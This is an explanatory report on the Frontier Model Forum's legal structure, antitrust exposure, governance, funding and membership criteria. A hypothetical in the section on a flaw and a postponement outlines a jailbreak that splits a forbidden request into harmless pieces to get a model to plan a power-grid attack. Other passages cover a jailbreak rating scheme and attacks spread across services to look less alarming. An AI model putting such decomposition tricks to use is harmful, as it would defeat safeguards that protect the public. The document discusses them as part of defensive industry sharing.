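# The Frontier Model Forum: legal structure, membership criteria and the 2025 information-sharing agreement

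## The Forum and the antitrust problem it faces

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit trade association through which leading AI companies work together on the most severe risks of their models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it on 26 July 2023 with the joint announcement in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, bringing the membership to six. Executive director Chris Meserole runs the Forum, and members' fees pay for it. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board with one person from each of the six companies.

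The Frontier Model Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards for the safety and security of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), to advance the science in this area, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. It concentrates on large risks to the public, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks. The 2023 announcement also aimed to support applications in fields like climate and cancer detection, but the current mandates don't include them. Leaving them out probably helps the Forum legally, because competitors who plan applications together are discussing products.

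Under the first mandate, the Forum publishes guidance, such as how a developer should write its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. Under the second, it manages the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research. One grant supported a 322-question test that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Under the third, the member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models.

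### Why rivals want to share

These companies compete for the same subscribers and business customers, so they may have little incentive to tell each other about a weakness.

Part of the answer is technical, because a method that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that researchers at one company may find risks that also affect other companies' models, and that the companies need to address these risks before hostile actors exploit them. Each developer also sees only the attacks on its own systems, so an attacker who spreads the work over several services looks less alarming to each developer than to someone who could see all of the activity.

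In autumn 2026 the Forum also released a common scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Ferreira (2026) covered it on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The scheme scores a jailbreak on what it lets an attacker do, how broad that gain is, how easy the method is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that without a common method, organisations may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend scarce time patching minor problems while serious ones wait.

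The companies have a commercial motive as well. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that its members want to get safety right partly because safer models are more useful. They presumably also expect that a disaster with one company's model would bring suspicion and regulation on all of them. The Forum, reporting on its own programme in its *Progress Update* of February 2026, says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer.

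The companies might want commitments from each other as well as information. Just Security describes a collective-action problem in which pressure to release stronger models cuts the time a company has to build safeguards and assess risks, because a company that takes longer loses ground. A mutual promise to take longer would solve this, but it would also be an agreement among competitors about when to sell, which US law treats very differently from sharing bug reports.

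### Agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 federal law, outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that there was an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained trade.

The agreement need not be written or spoken. Courts can infer one from conduct, and they often treat a trade association's rules as agreements among its members. But a company that acts on its own does not violate section 1, however much its decision affects the market. For example, section 1 did not prevent Anthropic from initially giving its Mythos model only to selected partners because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Parallel behaviour by rivals is not enough either. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to plead facts that suggest an actual agreement.

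Nearly every commercial contract restrains somebody, and since *Standard Oil* (1911) the courts have condemned only unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

The per se rule covers agreements that almost always harm competition: agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or territories, or cut output. Once the plaintiff proves such an agreement, the defendants lose. They may not argue that the price was fair or that their motives were good.

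Everything else falls under the rule of reason, where the court looks at actual effects. The Supreme Court set out the usual steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff first shows a substantial harm to competition in some market. The defendants then show a benefit to competition, such as a better product or a lower cost. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means would have achieved the same benefit. These cases take years and require a great deal of expert testimony, so a company may want to avoid one even if it expects to win.

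Antitrust penalties are severe enough to make lawyers cautious. The Department of Justice can bring criminal charges, normally for per se offences, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. State attorneys general and customers can also sue, so a friendly administration in Washington removes only part of the risk. Customers who win recover three times their losses.

### Exchanges of information

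Exchanging information can expose competitors to antitrust liability in two ways. The exchange can serve as evidence of a hidden price-fixing agreement, which is illegal per se. It can also be unlawful in itself under the rule of reason if it reduces competition among the sellers, even if they have not agreed on price or output. Most of the law on this comes from three decisions.

*United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) concerned makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States. Eighteen companies, with about 90% of the region's shipments, would tell a competitor on request the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and expected the same in return. The Supreme Court found an antitrust violation even though no company had promised to follow another's price, prices were drifting down and new factories were opening. It reasoned that the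 boxes were interchangeable, buyers chose on price, and a seller who knew a rival's quote tended to match it when it might otherwise have gone lower.

After *Container*, some lawyers thought that any exchange of prices might be illegal per se. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978). Plasterboard makers had telephoned each other to check what a competitor was offering a given customer, and the government prosecuted them criminally. The eight largest producers had about 94% of national sales. The Court held that exchanging prices and other information does not always harm competition and can make a market more efficient, so courts must consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It added that exchanges of current prices have the greatest potential to harm competition.

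In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York extended the analysis beyond prices of goods to pay. Fourteen oil and petrochemical companies had pooled detailed data on what they paid their professional and technical staff, and their representatives met to discuss the results. An employee sued, and the trial court dismissed the case. The appeals court revived it without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. The opinion, by Sonia Sotomayor, then a judge there, examined the features of the market and of the data that make an exchange suspect.

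We can draw a short list of warning signs from these cases and check whether an ordinary report about a flaw in a frontier model shows any of them.

| Feature | Why it raises the risk | A report about a model's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Few sellers | Each can watch the others and match them | Six member firms, several of them leading US developers |
| Current or future data | Rivals can adjust before customers notice | Most useful while the flaw is still open |
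| Named firms | Rivals learn who is planning what | Often has to identify the model, and so its maker |
| No public release | Customers gain nothing and cannot check | Publication could hand the method to attackers |

The jailbreak report does badly on every criterion. Worse, the usual remedies would ruin it. In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court approved an association's statistics on costs and past sales, largely because the association reported them in summary form and made them public. A wage survey can follow that model by waiting some months, averaging the figures and publishing them. But a jailbreak report that is months old and averaged over six companies is worthless, and publishing one may be dangerous.

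The report's subject protects it legally. *Container* and *Gypsum* were about prices and *Todd* was about pay, which the firms were competing on. A description of how to trick a model reveals no price, customer or launch date, and gives a competitor no obvious reason to compete less. Frontier models also differ from each other more than the cardboard boxes in *Container* did. The legal safety of an exchange between AI developers therefore depends heavily on keeping out competitively sensitive information, meaning facts such as prices, costs, customers, release dates and product plans that could help rivals compete less.

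### Safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a good enough purpose excuses an agreement that restrains competition.

The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a prospective client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society defended the ban as a public safety measure, arguing that engineers who had to bid against each other would offer low prices, skimp on design work, and produce unsafe bridges and buildings. The Court did not dispute that bad engineering kills people, but it held that the rule of reason does not allow this defense. A defendant may show that a restraint helps competition, but may not argue that competition itself harms the public. Congress had chosen competition in the Sherman Act, and an association that disagreed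 had to ask Congress to change the law.

The decision leaves plenty of room for joint work on safety, but a defendant cannot justify a restraint solely by arguing that it will save lives. The defendant has to argue that it benefits competition. If safety research gives customers a more reliable product, or lets them compare products they could not compare before, a court can count that as a benefit to competition.

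Companies have also used safety claims to hide attempts to exclude competitors. In the dispute behind *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit, which they had presented as a matter of fire risk. Judges who know this history are unlikely to accept an industry body's safety claims without scrutiny.

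### A flaw and a postponement

Suppose a researcher at one lab finds that splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces gets the lab's model to plan an attack on a power grid. The trick also works on a second lab's public model. The first lab sends the second a description of the trick under their standing arrangement to share such findings with each other.

This exchange is an agreement, but it is hard to identify a harm. The second lab fixes its model, customers of both labs get a better product, and the labs still compete on price, speed and everything else. Even Just Security, which argues for new legislation, presumes that existing law permits some sharing of this kind. But the first lab might also mention that the flaw affects a model due out in March, and that a large bank has held up its contract until the lab fixes the flaw. The purpose would be just as honest, but the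 second lab would learn a launch date and the state of a negotiation, and could then slow its own schedule or call the bank.

In the other case, both labs have new models that are very good at breaking into computers. Each thinks three more months of testing would be wise, but neither will wait while the other sells its model, so they agree to both wait until June.

This agreement would probably prevent more harm than the bug report, but it is in far greater legal danger because it fixes when two competitors will offer their products, and customers get both later than they would under competition. Just Security considers a similar agreement, in which several companies would limit new models to trusted customers for an initial period, and concludes that such coordination could resemble a restraint on output and so be illegal per se. It adds that public safety justifications for restraints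 like these fare poorly under the rule of reason. The labs would have to argue that rivalry leaves too little time for careful testing, just as the engineers in *Professional Engineers* argued, unsuccessfully, that competitive bidding leaves too little time for careful design. There would be no section 1 case if each lab had decided independently to wait.

The postponement example now resembles a real case. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued in federal court in California on 18 September 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and thereby reduced the value of paid subscriptions. All but SpaceXAI are members of the Forum. The complaint relies largely on the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's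 chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly responded in agreement.

These are allegations, and the first hurdle is whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. The people involved also disagreed about the law. In his essay, Amodei acknowledged the antitrust difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies don't need to wait for an exemption to begin the work.

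Specialists are also divided, though less than one might expect. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about a coordinated slowdown and printed their answers anonymously. Most opposed a special exemption, and several thought that ordinary antitrust principles could handle genuine cooperation. One objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all, saying that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and that the agencies have no expertise in it. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a practising lawyer, argues that the labs have more room for collective safety work than the talk of waivers implies.

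Much of this disagreement arises because writers have different conduct in mind. The optimists have a strong case on technical findings, and probably on standards that let each company set its own schedule. The pessimists have the stronger case on a joint delay, because the Supreme Court has already rejected almost the same argument for one.

Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter companies from sharing information even when the law would permit it. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often name their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Its writers helped develop the legislation they recommend, and they acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalry also keep the companies from cooperating. Meserole testified to Congress that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under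 antitrust law" even to discussing how to detect the copying of members' models (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The federal agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have given some reassurance, but the agencies withdrew them in late 2024.

### What the public can see

Whether the Forum stays within these limits depends on its internal rules, and outsiders can see little of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, five comments to government bodies, one research update, one piece of congressional testimony and news items. Together with the annual report and the pages on mission, governance and membership, these provide a fair amount of material on the Forum's views on AI risk. The *Publications* page includes the 28 March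 2025 announcement of the information-sharing agreement, but not the agreement itself. It also lists no bylaws or antitrust policy, and the website's menu has no entry for either.

In 2023 the founders said they would set up a charter, an executive board and an advisory board, according to an early Frontier Model Forum web page. The current governance page mentions an operating board of members' representatives. The Forum's list of publications does not include a charter. The Forum probably has written antitrust rules, since six companies with legal departments of this size are unlikely to meet regularly without them. Outsiders still know the terms of the 2025 agreement only from the Forum's own summaries, and cannot check how the Forum enforces them.

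The Frontier Model Forum's membership in December 2026 is unconfirmed. Its *Membership* page names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole (2026), in his written testimony of 4 June 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*, names the same six, as does a Just Security article written after 23 July. The Forum's announcement of its jailbreak ratings that autumn does not list the members. It quotes officials from all of these companies except Meta, but a missing quotation is poor evidence that Meta has left. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three companies, all founders of the Forum, plan a new safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027.

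## Choosing the legal form

The Forum is incorporated in Delaware as Frontier Model Forum Inc. and has an address in Palo Alto. For tax purposes it is a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the Internal Revenue Code, which also covers chambers of commerce. The founders could instead have set up a charity under section 501(c)(3). The choice affects who can control the organisation, who is likely to give it money and how much it has to disclose.

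### Business leagues and charities

The Treasury regulation, eCFR's *Business leagues, chambers of commerce, real estate boards, and boards of trade*, defines a business league as an association of persons that have a common business interest and whose purpose is to promote it. "Persons" includes corporations, according to *IRC 501(c)(6)* from the IRS, the US tax agency. The league may not carry on a regular business of a kind ordinarily run for profit, even if that business only covers its costs. Its work must improve conditions in one or more lines of business rather than provide particular services to individual persons. The IRS generally takes a line of business to be an entire industry, or all parts of an industry in one area, so a group of businesses that market a single brand does not qualify.

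A business league may run a surplus but may not pay it out to members. The IRS guide tells examiners to look for payments to members and find out the reason for each. Membership dues must also be a significant source of income, according to Ballotpedia's *501(c)(6)*.

The Forum's published guidance easily fits this definition because any developer can use it. The private exchange of jailbreaks fits slightly less well because only the six member firms receive the reports, so it looks more like a service to particular companies. The Forum could answer that safer leading models help the whole industry.

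A charity has to serve the public, and in return its donors can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income. Gifts to a business league aren't deductible as charitable donations, but a company can generally deduct its dues as a business expense. A business league therefore suits a company such as Microsoft but is a poor choice for philanthropists.

Companies may appoint a charity's directors, but the charity can lose its tax exemption if it serves those companies' private interests more than incidentally. A business league exists to serve its members' common interest, so a board made up entirely of their employees is normal. The founders intended to pay for the Forum and run it themselves, which probably explains why they chose a business league.

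### Lobbying

The IRS allows a 501(c)(6) business league to lobby on anything germane to its exempt purpose without risking its tax status, whereas charities can lobby only as an insubstantial part of their work. The league may have to tell members what share of their dues paid for lobbying, or else pay a tax on the amount. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying in Washington, is a 501(c)(6) organisation.

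The Forum's own policy is not to lobby, and its first tax return is consistent with this. On its Form 990 for July 2023 to June 2024, republished by the website Siviq, the Forum answered yes when asked whether it had spent at most $2,000 on lobbying, all of it in-house.

In his June 2026 testimony to Congress, Meserole explained the policy by saying that the country needs trusted and credible channels through which industry can pass on information about AI capabilities and risks. If the Forum tells a congressional committee that models have become much better at hacking, the committee has less reason to suspect that the Forum is building a case for a bill.

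The policy also helps the members avoid a dispute. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A Forum that lobbied would have had to side with some of its members against another or say nothing.

Not lobbying gives the Forum only limited credibility, since its member firms lobby for themselves. The Forum also submits comments to government bodies, and informing them can be hard to distinguish from advocacy. In the same testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. He named no bill, but he was still asking government for things that would suit the Forum's members.

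The Forum has given up joint petitioning of government, although antitrust law doesn't require it to. Genuine joint petitioning is one of the safest things competitors can do together under that law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry.

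### No antitrust immunity

Tax status doesn't protect an association from the Sherman Act, and neither does incorporating it as a separate company. The leading case is *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010). The football teams licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, which gave Reebok an exclusive ten-year licence to make hats with them. American Needle, a hat maker that had lost its own licence, sued. The teams argued that the licensing company was a single business and so couldn't conspire with itself.

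The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It set aside the corporate form and asked whether the arrangement joined separate decision-makers pursuing separate economic interests. The teams were independently owned and competed with each other, including in the market for their trademarks, so the licensing company's decisions about those trademarks were joint action by the teams. The Court sent the case back for analysis under the rule of reason. The football league itself was a 501(c)(6) organisation at the time, but that status did not protect it from antitrust scrutiny.

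The same reasoning would apply to the Forum's board. If the six representatives voted to bar members from releasing a model before it passes a certain test, a court would very likely treat the vote as an agreement among six competitors. It wouldn't matter that the Forum is a separate corporation or that its own staff drafted the rule.

An association doesn't restrain trade merely by expressing a view. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a manufacturer sued the institute, an oil industry association, for being slow to certify its new type of rod for oil wells. The federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for the institute. It said that a trade association is not by its nature a "walking conspiracy", and it found that buyers were still free to buy the rods without the certificate. The Forum's issue briefs resemble that certificate, as long as companies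 remain free to ignore them. The legal risk would rise if the Forum made its recommendations binding, and further if it punished companies that didn't comply.

### The board

According to the Siviq copy of the tax return, each voting member of the Forum may appoint one director. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report for 2024–25 names these six:

| Company | Board member | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
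| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Five of the six have titles in policy, public affairs, national security or responsible AI. Foster's title gives a field of business but not her function. None of the titles suggests responsibility for prices or sales.

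This lowers one antitrust risk. In *Container*, the companies exchanged price quotes that they could use in their next sale. A head of national security policy is less likely to know details of a customer's contract that a rival would want, and has less use for such details if a rival accidentally reveals them.

Choosing board members from policy departments does much less to reduce the risk that companies will agree to delay a release. These people may well know when a model is due for release, because they brief governments on it or help decide whether it is safe enough. They are also the people most likely to favour waiting. If they agreed on a date, the agreement could bind their companies just as much as one between sales directors. The board therefore still needs an agenda that lawyers have checked.

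Nobody on this list comes from outside the member firms. In 2023 the founders promised an advisory board through which outsiders would help guide strategy and priorities, according to the early Frontier Model Forum page. The board was still only planned in September 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum page of that date. It was to be a global board, with leaders from academia and civil society among others, that would "inform" the Forum's work, a weaker role than guiding its strategy. The 2026 Frontier Model Forum page has almost the same paragraph on governance but no longer includes the sentence about the advisory board. None of these pages explains why.

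Outside experts still contribute to the technical work. For example, the Frontier Model Forum brought internal and external biosafety specialists together every two months to discuss threats and tests. They can tell the Forum that a test is bad, but they have no vote on what the Forum works on or publishes.

The first tax return counts four of the five voting directors at the time as independent. On Form 990, a director can qualify as independent even while working for a company that funds and controls the organisation. Meserole, the fifth director, was the only one on the Forum's payroll, so the four independent directors must have been the representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

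In the Siviq copy, the Forum also reported that it had a conflict-of-interest policy, which directors sign every year, and that it kept minutes of board meetings. It reported having no whistleblower or document-retention policy. It explained that it had spent its first year developing its governing documents, so it may well have adopted more policies since.

### The money

The Frontier Model Forum reports operating revenue of $2 million for its 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Programmes apparently accounted for 55% of spending in 2024 and 61% in 2025, administration for 42% and 35%, and development for 3% and 4%.

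The return for July 2023 to June 2024 confirms the first revenue figure. Members paid $2,000,000 in dues, and other income came to $1,096. The Forum spent $1,026,420 and kept the remaining $974,676. The return can't confirm how the spending was divided, because the IRS requires charities, but not business leagues, to separate programme costs from administration on Form 990, and the Forum left those columns empty. The annual report is the only source for the following year's $3 million.

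Both revenue totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 per company, with four founders paying in the first year and six members in the second. The Forum was also owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024. The flat fee is a guess from round numbers, and the companies may pay different amounts.

In its first year, the Forum spent the most on salaries and benefits ($401,888), followed by legal fees ($202,278, about a fifth of all spending) and advertising ($165,105). The return doesn't show how much of the legal work concerned antitrust, and a new organisation needs lawyers for many purposes. Still, it was a lot of legal work for an organisation that hired its executive director in October 2023 and its first other employee in March 2024.

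### Independence from the members

The Forum describes itself as "industry-supported", which its accounts suggest is an understatement. In the first year, members supplied more than 99.9% of its revenue, and their employees held every board seat except the executive director's. Members commit to three years of funding, which gives the staff some security, but the same companies then decide whether to continue. The Forum would find it hard to publish a report that seriously embarrassed one member, and even harder to publish one that embarrassed all six.

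The usual reply is that these companies have the expertise. Few outsiders have tested an unreleased frontier model or seen what attackers try against one with millions of users. A body without the developers would know less and might write worse guidance. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, accepts that the labs have deep technical expertise and that it should inform the rules. But it argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them.

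The expertise argument is a good reason to have the companies' engineers in the working groups, but a weak reason to give the companies every board seat, because a few outside directors wouldn't displace any engineers. The Forum's documents are best read as informed statements of what six interested companies are willing to say jointly. This matters less for a description of a jailbreak, which other members can test, than for a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

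### A body with enforcement powers

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would take a more ambitious form than the Forum. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded, like the Forum, by its members' fees, but that it also writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed FINRA as a template for AI in July 2026.

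OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

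Without that oversight, the body would lack the feature of FINRA that matters most under antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private wires to a Texas securities dealer and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court allowed his antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. In *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1975), a case against FINRA's predecessor, the Court held that restrictions on trading in mutual fund shares were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had authority over them. An AI authority that penalised a developer for missing a standard, with no agency overseeing it, would be much more like the exchange in *Silver*.

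The question of who falls under the standards makes this worse. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says that the authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The planners don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, but could add them once their models are capable enough. Three leading companies would then decide which of their competitors' models need a test and what counts as passing. Some in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry.

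Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers have not been set out, so how far it could go in practice is still unclear. If it can only publish standards and certify auditors, it will be legally similar to the Forum. According to 李, in late September 2026 the planners were still debating whether the authority should test models itself, how it would divide that work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and who could join. They were also discussing candidates for the top posts, some of whom they had not yet approached. News outlets had reported no launch by early December.

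## Deciding who may join

The Forum has published two sets of membership criteria. In July 2023 its four founders opened membership to organisations that met three short conditions, listed in their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023). A longer set later replaced them.

The Frontier Model Forum had published the longer criteria on its membership page by June 2025, and its December 2025 annual report repeats their three headings. The accompanying definition of a frontier model dates from September 2024 or earlier and was still in force in September 2026. The Forum may have edited details of the criteria since mid-2025.

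| | July 2023 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Exceeds the most advanced existing models | Outperforms every other model widely deployed for at least 12 months |
| Ability | Develops and deploys frontier models | Has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale |
| Safety | Shows a strong commitment, by technical and institutional means | Publishes guidelines, reviews its models' safety, supports research and outside evaluation |
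| Contribution | Is willing to join in and support the Forum | Takes part in activities and pays for at least three years |

### The 12-month definition

The founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition could cover a new model just before its release but no model already on the market, because released models are among those a frontier model must exceed. The founders presumably meant something looser, such as companies working at the leading edge, but an applicant couldn't have known how far behind the leader it could be.

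The later definition compares a model with the best models of a year ago instead of the best model of today. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, judged by a range of conventional benchmarks or by assessments of high-risk capabilities. A company can therefore trail the leader by several months and still qualify. The Forum says it chose the wider definition to include more organisations that are in a position to contribute.

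That reason is sensible, because a company slightly behind the leader still sees attacks on its models and employs people who know how to stop them. The wider definition also keeps companies from losing and regaining eligibility every time a competitor releases a new model.

Legislators have mostly preferred a fixed number. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU law uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model, while California and New York use 10^26. A developer can work out from its own records how many operations it used, but a fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing. The Forum's definition adjusts as models improve, but somebody has to choose the benchmarks and decide what counts as outperforming, and the Forum has published no rule for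 either.

### The later criteria one by one

An applicant must first give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Benchmark results would help, as would records of its computing capacity or number of users. The rule doesn't strictly require the applicant to have a frontier model today. The change from "and" to "or" also means that a company could qualify through deployment alone. Amazon's cloud business sells access to Anthropic's Claude models, so Amazon could qualify this way even if its own models fell short. The Forum gives no figure for "at scale", which leaves existing members a lot of discretion.

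The documentation criterion leaves much less room for judgment, because anyone can check whether a company has met it. The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. A published frontier AI framework, the kind of risk policy on which the Forum issues guidance, would normally be enough. The membership page sets no minimum quality, so a thin document might pass.

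Next, the company must show that it assesses the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A written procedure naming the people who can stop a release would meet this criterion, though a record of a release they had stopped would be more convincing. The word "may" makes the criterion easy to satisfy, because reviewers need only have the power to delay a release, even if they have never used it.

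This criterion also creates an antitrust problem. The best evidence is an account of how the applicant decides when to launch, and the people judging it may work for the applicant's competitors. An account of a review now under way could reveal a release date, though an account of a delay two years ago is fairly harmless. The Forum could avoid the problem by having its own staff or an outside law firm examine the evidence and report only whether the applicant passed.

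The fourth requirement is support for AI safety research, including both outside evaluations of models and independent studies of AI's effects on society. Grants to universities would count, as would early access for a government testing institute. The Forum sets no minimum, so members must decide whether one grant and one outside test are enough.

Finally, the company must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. It meets this requirement by signing an undertaking. The Forum doesn't publish the fee, so a small company can't tell in advance whether it can afford to join.

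### Three applicants on 6 December 2026

Suppose three companies apply on 6 December 2026. They would have to beat the models that were widely deployed by 6 December 2025. The strongest of these included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, all released in November 2025.

The table compares the best scores in that group with those of two models from February 2026, one from Google, a member firm, and one from Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developers published these scores themselves.

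| Test | Best of the older models | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Z.ai's GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 94.3% | 86.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 45.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 51.4% | 50.4% |

If a model had to score higher on every test, Google's flagship of February 2026 would not meet the definition, because it fell 0.3 percentage points short on software bugs. Any sensible reading includes that model, so "outperforms" has to mean something like "is better on the whole". GLM-5 does not meet that standard. It scores higher only on the last test, and even that result is doubtful because Z.ai left out the questions that contain images. But GLM-5 is ten months old, and Chinese open-weight developers have lately trailed the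 American leaders by months, so Z.ai's current models would probably qualify.

"Widely deployed" is no clearer. On 4 December 2025, Google opened its Deep Think mode to subscribers on its most expensive plan. The mode scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, against 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Members would have to decide whether a product sold only on the top plan counts as widely deployed. Either way, the threshold will rise on 11 December 2026, a year after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9% on the same puzzles. An applicant near the threshold could qualify on 6 December 2026 and fail five days later with the same model.

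The second applicant is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok models. The safety research group FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 as one of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Those were tests of safeguards, so a strict judge would still want capability scores. But SpaceXAI trains and serves Grok, so it would have little trouble showing expertise and resources.

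The third is an imaginary start-up with 30 employees that adapts an open-weight model for laboratory work and sells it to a few hundred biologists.

| Criterion | Z.ai | SpaceXAI | The start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Probably passes with a current model | Very probably passes | Fails |
| Published guidelines | Must show the guidelines themselves | Passes | Could pass cheaply |
| Review that may delay release | Plausible, needs internal evidence | Passes on paper | Could pass on paper |
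| Research and outside evaluation | Plausible | Passes | Doubtful |
| Participation and funding | Could commit | Could commit | May not be able to pay |

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within set limits. Signing helps show that Z.ai acknowledges the risks, but the Forum also requires the guidelines to be public. The criterion on safety reviews is harder to apply to open-weight models, because Z.ai can delay a release but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Releasing open weights can't be disqualifying in itself, since Meta had done so for years when the Forum admitted it.

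US export controls are a larger obstacle for Z.ai than the membership criteria. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it. Published guidance is generally exempt, but members might need a licence to send Z.ai a confidential report on a model's weaknesses. Even if Z.ai met every criterion, they might therefore be unable to send it anything useful.

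SpaceXAI has a surprisingly good case for joining, on paper. Musk has warned about AI for years, and *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) names him among the executives who backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. In August 2025 his AI company, then called xAI, published a risk management framework that allows deployment only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. xAI was also among five large developers whose models the US government tests before release under a voluntary arrangement, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

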